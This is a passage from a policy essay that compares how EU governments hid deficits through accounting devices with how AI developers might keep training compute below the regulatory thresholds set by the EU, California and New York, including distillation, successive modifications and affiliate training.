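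Caselli and Wingender used recorded deficits and did not examine how governments reduced them. Some of the 1.5-point improvement could therefore have come from creative accounting, which their method cannot distinguish from real cuts.

Compute thresholds should produce clearer bunching than deficit limits, partly because their duties all apply at once. Developers can also choose roughly when to stop a training run, whereas a finance ministry cannot hit a deficit target exactly because tax receipts depend on the economy. This is an inference from how the two totals arise, and the bunching would be visible only if enough developers trained models near a threshold.

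### A formula that counts the deficit twice

Alves and colleagues argue that much of the alarm about stock-flow adjustments comes from calculating them wrongly. Statistical offices usually publish a government's balance, which is negative when there is a deficit. In the opening example the balance is −3, so the correct calculation adds it to the change in debt. Researchers get a very different answer if they subtract it instead, or if they subtract the primary balance, which leaves out interest payments. If interest is €1 billion, the primary balance is −2.

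| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the balance (correct) | 5 + (−3) | 2 |
| Subtract the balance | 5 − (−3) | 8 |
| Subtract the primary balance | 5 − (−2) | 7 |

Using the wrong sign turns an adjustment of 2 into 8 because it adds the deficit of 3 twice instead of removing it. Every country with a large deficit then appears to have a large adjustment, even if it has hidden nothing. Three governments with a true adjustment of 2 and deficits of 1, 3 and 6 would appear to have adjustments of 4, 8 and 14.

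Alves and colleagues simulated data in which the true adjustment had no relationship to the primary balance. The two faulty methods still produced correlations of −0.91 and −0.94. They then applied the wrong-sign and correct formulas to the 27 EU countries for 1995–2024:

| Measure | Wrong sign | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average adjustment, % of GDP | +2.8 | −2.4 |
| Correlation with the primary balance | −0.77 | −0.13 |
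| Average in the euro area's periphery, 2008–2015, % of GDP | +14.5 | −0.5 |

With the correct sign, adjustments also did little to predict a country's primary balance one to five years later. This seriously weakens any argument that used a faulty formula to show that adjustments warn of future fiscal trouble.

It is less clear who used the wrong sign. Alves and colleagues criticize research on hidden fiscal risk and on creative accounting, but they do not identify an earlier study that made the error. Von Hagen and Wolff, Reischmann, and *Fiscal Rules and Creative Accounting in the EU* all state the correct identity.

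The error would also have worked against von Hagen and Wolff's result. They found that large adjustments went with small deficits after 1998, while the wrong sign makes large adjustments go with large deficits. Alves and colleagues describe a strong negative correlation between the adjustment and the balance as the foundation of the creative-accounting literature. This is a positive correlation with the deficit, the reverse of what von Hagen and Wolff reported.

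GDP growth also distorts the corrected series, because the series uses changes in the ratio of debt to GDP. Suppose GDP in the opening example grows from €100 billion to €104 billion. The debt of €65 billion is then 62.5% of GDP and the deficit is 2.9%, so the method gives an adjustment of 62.5 − 60 − 2.9, or −0.4% of GDP. The true adjustment is still €2 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. Von Hagen and Wolff avoided this error by dividing the change in the amount of debt by GDP.

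The same thing happens with real figures. Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 2.9% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026) reports that EU debt rose from 80.7% to 81.7% of GDP in 2025 while the deficit was 3.1%. The ratio method subtracts the deficit from the 1.0-point rise in debt and gives an adjustment of −2.1 points, but growth and inflation also lower the debt ratio without any repayment.

GDP growth could account for most of the negative average that Alves and colleagues found, which they attribute to privatisations, sales of financial assets and changes in valuation. Average debt in their data was about 60% of GDP, so if nominal GDP grew by 4% a year, growth alone would contribute about −2.3 points a year, against a reported average of −2.4. Growth may also have affected the correlation of −0.13, since deficits tend to be large when growth is low. Their demonstration that the wrong sign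 creates false correlations is sound, but their estimate of the true adjustment is much less secure.

### Honest errors

Honest mistakes can also produce the pattern that von Hagen and Wolff treated as evidence of evasion, in which large adjustments go with small deficits. Suppose the true deficit is €3 billion, the debt grows by €5 billion, and a tax office overstates its receipts by €1 billion. The recorded deficit is then €2 billion, which leaves an adjustment of €3 billion. If the office instead understates its receipts by €1 billion, the recorded deficit is €4 billion and the adjustment is €1 billion. Any error in the deficit that does not affect the debt changes the adjustment by the same amount in the opposite direction.

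Such errors are common but seem to be small. The European Commission's *Reporting to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) compares the figures that governments submitted in April and October 2025. Apart from the effect of changes in GDP, revisions worsened the reported 2024 balance in 12 countries and improved it in seven, mainly because of updated tax and budget data and changes in classification. The largest revision was 0.4 points of GDP, in Croatia, and most were about 0.1 or less.

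If adjustments typically varied by 2 points of GDP around their average, errors alone could produce von Hagen and Wolff's effect of 0.25 only if they varied by about 1 point. That is several times the size of the usual revisions in 2025, but revisions include only the errors that someone found, and the data from 1998–2003 may have been worse.

The years before 1998 provide a better check. Tax offices made mistakes then too, yet von Hagen and Wolff found almost no correlation in those years. Honest errors could explain the later result only if they grew suddenly just as the deficit limit began to bind. Timing effects such as licence sales could have grown that way, so the comparison makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

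### Averages and individual cases

The aggregate evidence supports the claim that EU deficit limits led some governments to hide borrowing, probably those for which the limit was tightest, but it does not establish how much they hid. The average adjustment is not an estimate of evasion, because the adjustment includes Finnish pension savings and leaves out the debts of companies outside the government accounts.

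Individual cases are much better documented. The Treuhandanstalt, the holding company that took over East Germany's state-owned industries, had debts outside the federal government's accounts. When it was dissolved, the government assumed 204 billion Deutschmarks of its debt, and in 1995 the rise in Germany's recorded debt exceeded its deficit by more than 6% of GDP. Von Hagen and Wolff report that the German statistical office wanted to count the sum towards the deficit as well, but the finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected and Eurostat accepted his view.

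In this case the amount, the vehicle, the minister's objection and the official ruling are all on record. The case also shows how badly the adjustment can date evasion, because the large figure appeared in 1995, when the government acknowledged the debt, rather than while the debt was building up. Belgium's 1996 booking operation also became known without a statistical test, through a newspaper report the following January.

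Researchers who study AI developers will have far fewer observations than economists who study deficits. Von Hagen and Wolff used 263 observations in their main regression, and their result is still open to dispute. If a developer miscounts its compute to stay below a threshold, an investigator will probably find better evidence in that developer's training logs than in the distribution of compute totals across the industry.

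## Off-balance-sheet bodies and compute spent by others

A government can borrow through an off-balance-sheet vehicle, a body that spends or borrows on its behalf but is not included in its accounts. While the vehicle runs up debt, the stock-flow adjustment stays at zero because neither the deficit nor the recorded debt includes the loans. The borrowing appears later, when the government takes over the debt or statisticians add the vehicle to its accounts.

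### How borrowing leaves the accounts and comes back

Suppose a country's GDP stays at €100 billion. Its government starts out owing €50 billion and runs an ordinary deficit of €3 billion a year, exactly at the EU limit. It also wants to build a railway that costs €2 billion a year for three years. If the transport ministry pays, the deficit will be 5% of GDP in each of those years. Instead, a state-owned rail company borrows the money, and in the fourth year statisticians decide that the company belongs in general government. Ignoring interest, the accounts look like this, in billions of euros:

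| Year | Recorded deficit | Recorded debt | Rail company's debt outside the accounts | Stock-flow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 53 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 59 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 68 | 0 | 6 |

The government ends up owing €68 billion, the same as if the ministry had paid. But it never reported a deficit above 3%, and its recorded debt stayed under the 60% limit for three years. Unless statisticians also revise the earlier deficits, no reported deficit will ever include the €6 billion.

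EU accounting rules exclude a state-owned company from general government if it sells its services on a market, which broadly means that its sales cover at least half its costs. The boundary of general government therefore itself depends partly on a numeric limit.

### Public authorities in American states

Many American states limit how much the state itself may borrow. Von Hagen and Wolff summarise several studies of how such limits affect borrowing. Von Hagen (1991) found that states under fiscal restraints replaced restricted kinds of debt with unrestricted kinds. Bunch (1991) and Sbragia (1996) found that debt limits led to more borrowing by public authorities, such as toll-road agencies, which borrow in their own name. Kiewiet and Szakaly (1996) found that limits on state borrowing shifted borrowing to local governments.

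The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and not all of the findings describe evasion. A bridge authority that repays its loans from tolls costs taxpayers nothing, whereas one that repays them from rent paid by the state has in effect issued state debt. When a county borrows for a school that the state would otherwise have built, the county's taxpayers owe the money, so this is closer to substitution than to creative accounting.

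The EU's limits can't be avoided by shifting borrowing to local governments, the device that Kiewiet and Szakaly described, because they cover general government, which includes local government. Borrowing by a German state or a French town adds to the national total. Governments can still avoid the limits, mainly by borrowing through state-owned companies.

### The Treuhandanstalt and the bad banks

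When the Treuhandanstalt, the holding company for East Germany's industries, closed at the end of 1994, its debt passed to a federal redemption fund. Eurostat kept this debt out of the deficit. The debt was more than 6% of GDP, so counting it would have put the deficit at twice the EU limit even if the rest of the budget had balanced.

Germany's next large reclassification followed the financial crisis. Two banks, Hypo Real Estate and WestLB, had transferred roughly €240 billion of assets to bad banks, which are companies that take over a failing bank's doubtful loans and gradually wind them down. According to Alves and colleagues, statisticians reclassified these bad banks into the government sector, and Germany's debt rose from 74.4% of GDP in 2009 to 83.2% in 2010. Alves and colleagues describe the rise of almost nine points as having no matching deficit. That is true of most of the rise,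 but part of it came from the ordinary deficit Germany also ran in 2010.

The bad banks' debt also overstated what taxpayers stood to lose. EU rules count gross debt, which includes everything a bad bank owes and ignores the value of its loans. A bad bank that owes €100 billion and holds loans worth €90 billion adds €100 billion to government debt, although the likely loss is €10 billion. The Treuhandanstalt had already sold most of its companies when it closed, so it had far fewer assets left to offset its debt.

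### The risk test for public-private partnerships

In a public-private partnership, a private company builds and runs a road, school or hospital, and the government or the users pay for it over several decades. Von Hagen and Wolff note that governments can use these partnerships to hide deficits in ways that the stock-flow adjustment will not automatically reveal.

A hospital might cost €500 million and take two years to build. If it belongs on the government's books, it adds €250 million to the deficit in each of those years and €500 million to the debt. If it belongs on the company's books, the government records only the yearly fee it pays the company, perhaps €40 million for 25 years.

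Since February 2004, Eurostat has decided between these treatments by asking who bears the risk. The hospital stays off the government's books only if the private company bears the construction risk (delays and cost overruns) and at least one of two others: availability risk, where the company earns less if the building is unusable or badly run, and demand risk, where its income depends on how many people use the building.

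| Contract | Construction risk | Availability risk | Demand risk | Whose books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price; the fee falls if wards close | Company | Company | Government | Company's |
| Fixed price; the government pays the full fee regardless | Company | Government | Government | Government's |
| The government covers overruns; the company earns its income from users | Government | Company | Company | Government's |

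Eurostat's later guidance also considers government guarantees and financing, which can shift risk back to the taxpayer. Because the test concerns risk, a government cannot pass it just by putting the hospital in a company's name. But the result is all or nothing, so negotiators know exactly how much risk they must transfer, and a contract that barely passes keeps the whole €500 million off the books.

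### What the AI laws count

A comparable test for compute would assign computation to the model that gained from it, whoever paid for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this idea as a general rule, under which providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines contain several exceptions to the rule.

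California and New York define the compute count in almost the same words (Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Both include compute used for the original training run and for any significant changes the developer later makes to an existing model. The table compares the two approaches on a plain reading, which no court has yet tested.

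| Compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Not counted | Not counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Further training by an unrelated company | That company becomes a provider above one third of the original compute | That company is covered only if it uses enough compute itself |
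| Work by a contractor | Counted for the company that commissioned the model | Probably counted if the commissioning company initiated the training |
| Work by a sister company | Depends on whether it acted on the provider's behalf | Its revenue counts; its compute is not mentioned |

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student gains ability that the developer would otherwise have had to use its own compute to produce. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the teacher, whoever owns the teacher, but it does count the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data for the student, including data the developer discards.

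Suppose a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer then uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model on answers the teacher generated. The teacher generated ten answers for every one the developer kept, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

| What the count includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| The above plus the answers the developer kept | 8.3 × 10^24 |
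| The above plus the discarded answers (the EU's method) | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The above plus the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 |

Counting the compute used to generate the discarded answers puts the student just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If the teacher's training counted too, the total would also exceed the American threshold.

If the answers were public, the Commission would not count the computation that produced them, because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The student's counted compute would then return to 8 × 10^24. However, publishing the answers would also give them to competitors.

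Estimating the total is harder when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer buys answers and cannot see how much computation went into them. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25 could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith and be within that margin.

Generating data can also take far more computation than training on it. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate and about 10^11 FLOP to train on. A count that excluded data generation would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

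Even so, Erben and colleagues recommended counting less synthetic data than the Commission does. They would include data that depends on the current state of the model in training, such as AlphaGo Zero's moves, and a teacher's "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. They would leave out data that developers could reuse to train other models, like any standard dataset. On that view, the teacher's written answers in the example would not count even if they were private, and the student would stay below the threshold.

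In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, written before the guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times, and urged regulators to allow for this. With a tenfold adjustment, a student that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25. They concede that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings. Ten is also the upper end, so applying it to every student would bring in many models that had saved much less compute.

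The rules are less clear when one company owns both teacher and student. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. If the student counts as a continuation of the teacher, the provider's duties for the teacher also cover the student. If the student had its own large pre-training run, it is probably a new model, and its compute count excludes the teacher's training.

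New York's original act avoided this problem by covering distilled models directly. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the clause applied when a developer used a frontier model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities, and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The clause would have covered the student in the example if its training had cost that much, even though its compute was far below 10^26. Officials would also have had to judge whether the two models had similar capabilities. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment removed the clause, so a student in New York now falls under the law only if its own count exceeds 10^26.

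### The one-third rule

Companies often take a finished model from another developer and train it further. Under the EU guidelines, a company that does so becomes the provider of the modified model if its further training uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. *EU Commission* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, explains that this applies only to outside companies. Further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model.

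The limit is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more computation in a larger model. A company that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original posed systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP if it was an ordinary general-purpose model.

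| Original model | Does the modifier know its compute? | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26, systemic risk | Yes | 1 × 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^26, systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × 10^23, no systemic risk | Yes | 2 × 10^23 |
| 6 × 10^23, no systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For the largest model in the table, the limit is thirty times lower when the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore disadvantages companies that build on its model, and those companies benefit from any credible estimate that the compute was high.

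The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion. That threshold may be too high. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute, and they recommended that the American threshold count fine-tuning above 15%. Their recommendation did not address who should be the provider, but their work suggests that a model can change noticeably well before a modifier reaches one third.

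Who does the training can also determine whether anyone has the systemic-risk duties. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and later training adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. If the original company did both, it would have to notify the Commission. If an unrelated company did the later training, neither would have to, although the model would be the same. The original company's count would stay at 9 × 10^24, and the second company would not become a provider, because its 2 × 10^24 is below its limit of 3 × 10^24.

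### Several modifications below one third

The guidelines do not explain how to count successive modifications. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the limit for a modifier is 1 × 10^25. An outside company modifies it four times, using 0.8 × 10^25 each time. By the end, 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP has gone into the model, more than twice the original amount. The company would become a provider at the second modification if the compute is added up, but never if each modification is judged separately.

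| Method | Comparison (× 10^25 FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each modification against the original model | 0.8 against 1.0 every time | Never a provider |
| All the company's modifications against the original model | 1.6 against 1.0 after two | A provider from the second modification |
| Each modification against the model it started from | 0.8 against a limit that rises from 1.0 to 1.8 | Never a provider |

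The Commission would have good grounds for adding the four together. One third is only an indicative criterion, and the test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that split one long training programme into four would struggle to argue that each part was separate.

It would be much harder to add up the compute used by unrelated companies that each build on the previous company's model. If eight companies in a row each added just under a third of the compute used so far, the total would grow almost tenfold without any of them becoming a provider under the last method in the table. The final model would probably be weaker than one designed from the start to use that much compute, because fine-tuning usually leaves the model the same size. Such a chain seems unlikely to arise by design, since eight separate companies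 would have to cooperate, but it could happen without any plan when developers keep building on openly available models.

By contrast, the Commission's rule on reused weights (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) can count too much compute. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues point out that merging does not raise capabilities in proportion to the combined compute. Gross debt similarly includes a bad bank's borrowing in full, whatever its assets are worth.

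### Affiliates, contractors and buyers

The state laws leave a similar gap when two companies share the training. In both states, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and an affiliate continues with another 4 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 appears to make it a frontier model, but it may have no frontier developer because neither company has passed the threshold alone.

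A court could close the gap by counting the compute from the original run, as well as from the affiliate's own run, toward the affiliate's total. But that reading would also make any company that lightly adapted a very large open model a frontier developer, which legislators probably did not intend. New York's law offers a better route. It defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could treat two sister companies that planned the training together as one developer. Common ownership alone would not be enough, because New York, like California, mentions affiliates only in its revenue test.

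Contractors create less of a problem. Under the EU guidelines, a company that has a model built for it and puts it on the market under its own name is the provider, even if someone else ran the computers. Under the American state laws, the company that ordered the work has probably "initiated the training", and it intends to use the necessary compute even if it rents the chips.

The original New York bill, in the State Senate's text, also transferred the developer's duties to a person who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, provided that the seller kept none of those rights. The amended act's definitions contain no such rule and are based on who did the training, so a company that buys a finished model and deploys it would not appear to be its developer.

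### Where the pressure should gather

The fiscal evidence suggests that developers will be drawn to arrangements where compute counts toward a threshold or not depending on who owns it. The German cases and the American studies are good evidence that governments move borrowing outside a limit's scope, but they do not show how much compute an AI developer would move.

Cooperation between independent AI companies should be rarer than the fiscal cases imply. A government keeps control of its rail company, whereas a developer that lets a competitor finish training its model must hand over the weights, which may be its most valuable asset. The prediction is therefore strongest for sister companies, joint ventures and close commercial partners, and weak for unrelated companies.

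Distillation is a poor test of the prediction. Developers would distil models even without a threshold, because smaller models are cheaper to run for customers, so even a sharp increase in distillation would be weak evidence of evasion. Stronger evidence would be a company transferring a half-trained model to an affiliate shortly before its own compute count reached the threshold, with no other business reason for the transfer.

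Compute used elsewhere is also less likely than hidden debt to come to light on its own. The Treuhandanstalt's lenders expected repayment, so the German government eventually had to acknowledge the debt. Computation creates no such obligation, so a company's share of the training can stay out of the count indefinitely. The nearest equivalent to the reclassification of the bad banks is the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the Commission has to know enough about the model to use that power.

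## Shifting the date on which spending or compute counts

A government can also keep an item in its own accounts but change the year in which it counts. The EU tests the deficit over a calendar year and the debt on 31 December. Moving the due date of a tax payment from 2 January to 30 December therefore improves this year's deficit instead of next year's.

The gain lasts only as long as the government keeps repeating the shift on a larger scale. For example, if the underlying deficit is 3.5% of GDP every year, the finance ministry can report exactly 3% by bringing forward enough of next year's revenue.

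| Year | Underlying deficit | Revenue already taken by the year before | Revenue brought forward | Reported deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4, when it stops | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.0 |

Permanently changing the payment schedule avoids this problem. In 1998 Greece changed how often companies paid withheld income tax and so collected thirteen months of it in one year, a gain that Koen and van den Noord put at 0.2% of GDP. Later years presumably had the usual twelve months, so the gain would be reversed only if Greece changed the schedule back.

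### One-off measures in the EU

Koen and van den Noord listed the one-off measures and accounting operations of 15 EU countries from 1993 to 2003. They left out anything worth less than 0.1% of GDP or not publicly known, so the list understates the total. These are some of the larger entries that moved money between years:

| Measure | Country and year | Gain, % of GDP | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
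| Lump sum for taking over France Télécom's pensions | France, 1997 | 0.5 | Pensions |
| Lump sum for taking over Belgacom's pensions | Belgium, 2003 | 1.9 | Pensions |
| Sale of future lottery income | Greece, 2000 | 0.6 | Lottery income |
| Sale of overdue tax and social security claims | Portugal, 2003 | 1.4 | Any arrears recovered |
| Postponed tax refunds | Finland, 1994 | 1.3 | Refunds |
| Unpaid wages | Greece, 1995 | 0.7 | Wages |
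| "Eurotax", a refundable tax | Italy, 1997 | 0.6 | Refunds |

Some of these sums decided whether a country met the limit. Italy initially reported a deficit of 2.7% for 1997, the year that determined who could join the euro. Without the Eurotax, it would have been 3.3%. Portugal reported 2.8% for 2003. Without the sale of tax claims and a transfer of postal workers' pensions worth 0.9%, it would have been 5.1%. Belgium's motive must have been different, since without the Belgacom payment its small surplus in 2003 would have been a deficit of only 1.7%.

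Measures of all kinds appeared in 60% of the cases where the deficit would otherwise have exceeded 3%, and in 32% of the rest. This comparison is slightly circular because Koen and van den Noord calculated what the deficit would otherwise have been by adding the measures back, so a large measure can itself push the calculated deficit above 3%.

In a securitisation, such as the sale of lottery income, a government transfers future income to a specially created company, which borrows against it and passes the cash to the government. If the lottery earns €200 million a year, the government might receive €900 million now and give up five years of income. Economically this is a loan, and in July 2002 Eurostat ruled that sales of future income with no existing asset behind them count as borrowing. It applied the same rule when the company pays the government over 15% less than an asset's market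 price. Eurostat reclassified the Greek deals that year, which is partly why Greece's reported debt rose from 99.7% to 107% of GDP between March and November.

In a sale and leaseback, a government sells a building and rents it back. If it sells an office block for €100 million and pays €7 million a year in rent, the total rent exceeds the sale price after about 14 years. Koen and van den Noord mention sale and leaseback only for American states, which also moved paydays and delayed tax refunds after the recession of the early 2000s. Their European entries include sales of public buildings, such as Belgium's in 2001 (0.2% of GDP), but do not record whether the government rented the buildings back.

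### France Télécom's pensions

France Télécom, the state telephone company, had to pay the pensions of its civil servants. At the end of 1996 these liabilities came to €24 billion, for 150,000 employees and 70,000 pensioners. The government wanted to sell shares in France Télécom, but liabilities of that size would have damaged the company's solvency. The state therefore took over the pensions in 1997 and received €5.7 billion in return, according to Paul and Schalck in *Transfers to the government of public corporation pension liabilities*.

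France counted the €5.7 billion as revenue but did not count the promised pensions, and it reported a deficit of 3.0% of GDP for 1997. Without the payment, the deficit would have been 3.5%. The IMF's *Disappearing Deficits* (2012) explains that government accounts do not treat future pension payments as a liability, even though they have a real cost.

The cost was then spread over many years. By 2005, pensions earned before 1997 were costing about €330 million a year. At that rate they would use up the €5.7 billion in about 17 years, ignoring interest, and Paul and Schalck expect such payments to continue for more than 50 years. Each year's cost was below 0.05% of GDP, too little to attract much attention, while the gain was ten times as large and came in the year it was needed.

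Paul and Schalck, who worked at the Bank of France, consider the price of the France Télécom transfer fair, though this is hard to judge because the payment covered less than a quarter of the stated liability. They accept that the state was underpaid in 2006, when it took over €70 billion of the post office's pension liabilities for €2 billion. They argue that the France Télécom transfer made privatisation possible, and the state later raised about €17 billion by selling shares. A transfer can therefore have a good economic reason and still be timed to meet a limit.

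France repeated the operation in 2005 with its electricity and gas companies, and the timing was more obviously artificial. The companies paid 40% of their lump sum at once and the rest in instalments until 2020, but France recorded all of it, 0.5% of GDP, in 2005. That helped France to end the EU's disciplinary procedure against it. The unpaid instalments increased the stock-flow adjustment, so anyone comparing the deficit with the change in debt could have noticed them.

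### Italy's Superbonus

Italy's Superbonus, introduced in 2020, gave tax credits to people who renovated their homes. The credits counted toward the deficit when the state granted them, but they added to the debt only when people used them to pay less tax and the government borrowed to replace the lost cash. Alves and colleagues cite this delay as a source of large stock-flow adjustments.

Il Sole 24 Ore reports that new Superbonus spending added €5.3 billion to Italy's deficit in 2025, while taxpayers used €44.2 billion of older credits, which added only to the debt. The deficit was €70 billion, or 3.1% of GDP, according to The Peninsula's *Italy's public deficit falls but still above EU ceiling* (2026). It would have been about 5.1% of GDP if the older credits had counted in the year taxpayers used them.

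This was not necessarily evasion, because the earlier deficits already included the cost. Italy's deficit was 7.1% of GDP in 2023, when the EU had suspended its limits because of the pandemic and the energy crisis. The accounting put most of the cost in years when a deficit above 3% of GDP had no consequences, but that does not show that Italy chose the dates for this reason.

Italy's 2025 deficit also shows that governments cannot always shift a date when they need to. Cinelli and Fonte report for Reuters that a deficit of 3.0% of GDP could have let Italy leave the EU's disciplinary procedure a year early. The actual figure was 3.1%, a difference of roughly €2 billion, which was less than half of that year's new Superbonus spending. In April 2026 the statistics agency, Istat (2026), lowered its estimate of the deficit by €905 million after it received complete data on the Superbonus and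 other items, but the ratio stayed at 3.1%.

### Germany's €60 billion

Germany's constitutional "debt brake" normally limits the federal government's structural borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year, or about €13 billion in 2021. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency. It did so on 23 April 2021 because of the pandemic, and raised the borrowing it had authorised for that year by €60 billion, to about €240 billion.

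The government turned out not to need the extra €60 billion, which was nearly five times a normal year's borrowing allowance. Parliament transferred the unused borrowing permission to the Energy and Climate Fund, a special fund without legal independence, so that the government could spend the money in later years. The law took effect in February 2022 but applied retroactively from 1 January 2021. The €60 billion therefore counted as debt for 2021, when the limit was suspended, although the government would borrow most of it later, when the limit might apply again.

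A group of 197 opposition members of parliament from the CDU/CSU challenged the law. On 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void for three reasons, each sufficient on its own (*Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, 2023).

1. **The link to the emergency was too weak.** The government argued that spending on climate protection and digitalisation would help the economy to recover. The court gives parliament wide discretion in an emergency, but less as time passes and as parliament borrows repeatedly. The pandemic was almost two years old, and parliament had not explained why the €60 billion went unspent or what the fund's earlier pandemic money had achieved. The fund had also planned its programmes before the pandemic.
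2. **Permission to borrow belongs to one year.** Parliament must declare an emergency separately for each year, and emergency borrowing may pay only for measures taken in that year. Unused permission normally expires on 31 December, and a special fund cannot be used to get around this. If an emergency continued, parliament could declare it again and authorise what was needed.
3. **The law came too late.** A budget is a plan, so parliament has to adopt any changes before the year ends. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) applies this to supplementary budgets too.

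The ruling cut the fund by €60 billion and left parliament to find another way to pay for commitments the fund could no longer meet. The court did not decide whether the law also broke the constitution's requirement of clear and accurate budgets, because it did not need to.

The second reason is the most relevant to other numeric limits. The government openly recorded the €60 billion as borrowing, but in a year when there was room for it. The court responded by tying permission to borrow to the year in which the money was used.

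### When compute starts to count

Compute thresholds apply to a model's total training compute, however long training takes, rather than to a yearly amount, and that total never falls. A government that brings revenue forward has less the next year, but a developer that delays part of its training only postpones crossing the threshold. The remaining question is which duties the developer can avoid in the meantime.

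The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total compute before starting the large pre-training run, because providers must allocate chips well in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, and the notice must give the estimate and how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep monitoring the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, in case the total later exceeds the threshold.

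Erben and colleagues suggest that developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts. They recommend a first notice when the developer settles its compute allocation, a second after training and a third when the model is final. A regulator would learn little about risk from the first notice, since there would be no model to test.

Late notice does not postpone a provider's duties under EU rules. If the Commission finds that a provider failed to report a model above the threshold, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the provider. If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold, the duties start only when it informs the provider.

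The rules for each stage differ between the EU and California:

| Stage | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Provider estimates the total and gives notice if it will exceed 10^25 | Duties begin when a developer starts training and intends to exceed 10^26 |
| During training | Notice within two weeks of crossing or foreseeing it | No notice of the compute total |
| Internal use before release | Can count as placing the model on the market | Large developers send the state summaries of the risks |
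| Release | Duties for models on the market apply | Developer publishes a transparency report |
| Training after release | Commission adds it to the same model's total | Later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes count |

New York and Illinois go further at the first stage, because of the disclosure statement they require from large developers.

The EU's rules are least settled on internal use. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that a bank built and used to decide on loans would probably qualify. An unreleased model that a developer used only to speed up its own research might not, because the AI Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. It is also unclear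 how far the duty to give notice binds a developer that doesn't plan to release its model.

Developers can postpone some of their duties by keeping a model internal for longer. For large developers in California, this mainly delays the transparency report, because they must assess the risks of internal use anyway. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send summaries of these assessments, so they would gain more from waiting. Developers also have a strong commercial reason not to wait, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers.

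### Counting each run or the whole model

Suppose a provider trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains the same model with another 6 × 10^24. A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not apply if it counted each run separately, but it would apply if it counted them together, because the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Under a per-run rule, a provider could split 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training into six runs of about 8.3 × 10^24 and avoid the law's obligations.

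The difference resembles the one between a deficit limit and a debt limit. A government that borrows 3% of GDP every year never breaks a 3% deficit limit, but if its economy does not grow, its debt ratio rises by 30 percentage points in ten years.

Both the EU and the American states count compute cumulatively, which prevents a single developer from splitting it in this way. A cumulative rule should also remain workable for longer than a per-run test because, as Erben and colleagues note, continuous and multi-stage training makes it increasingly unclear what a single "training run" is.

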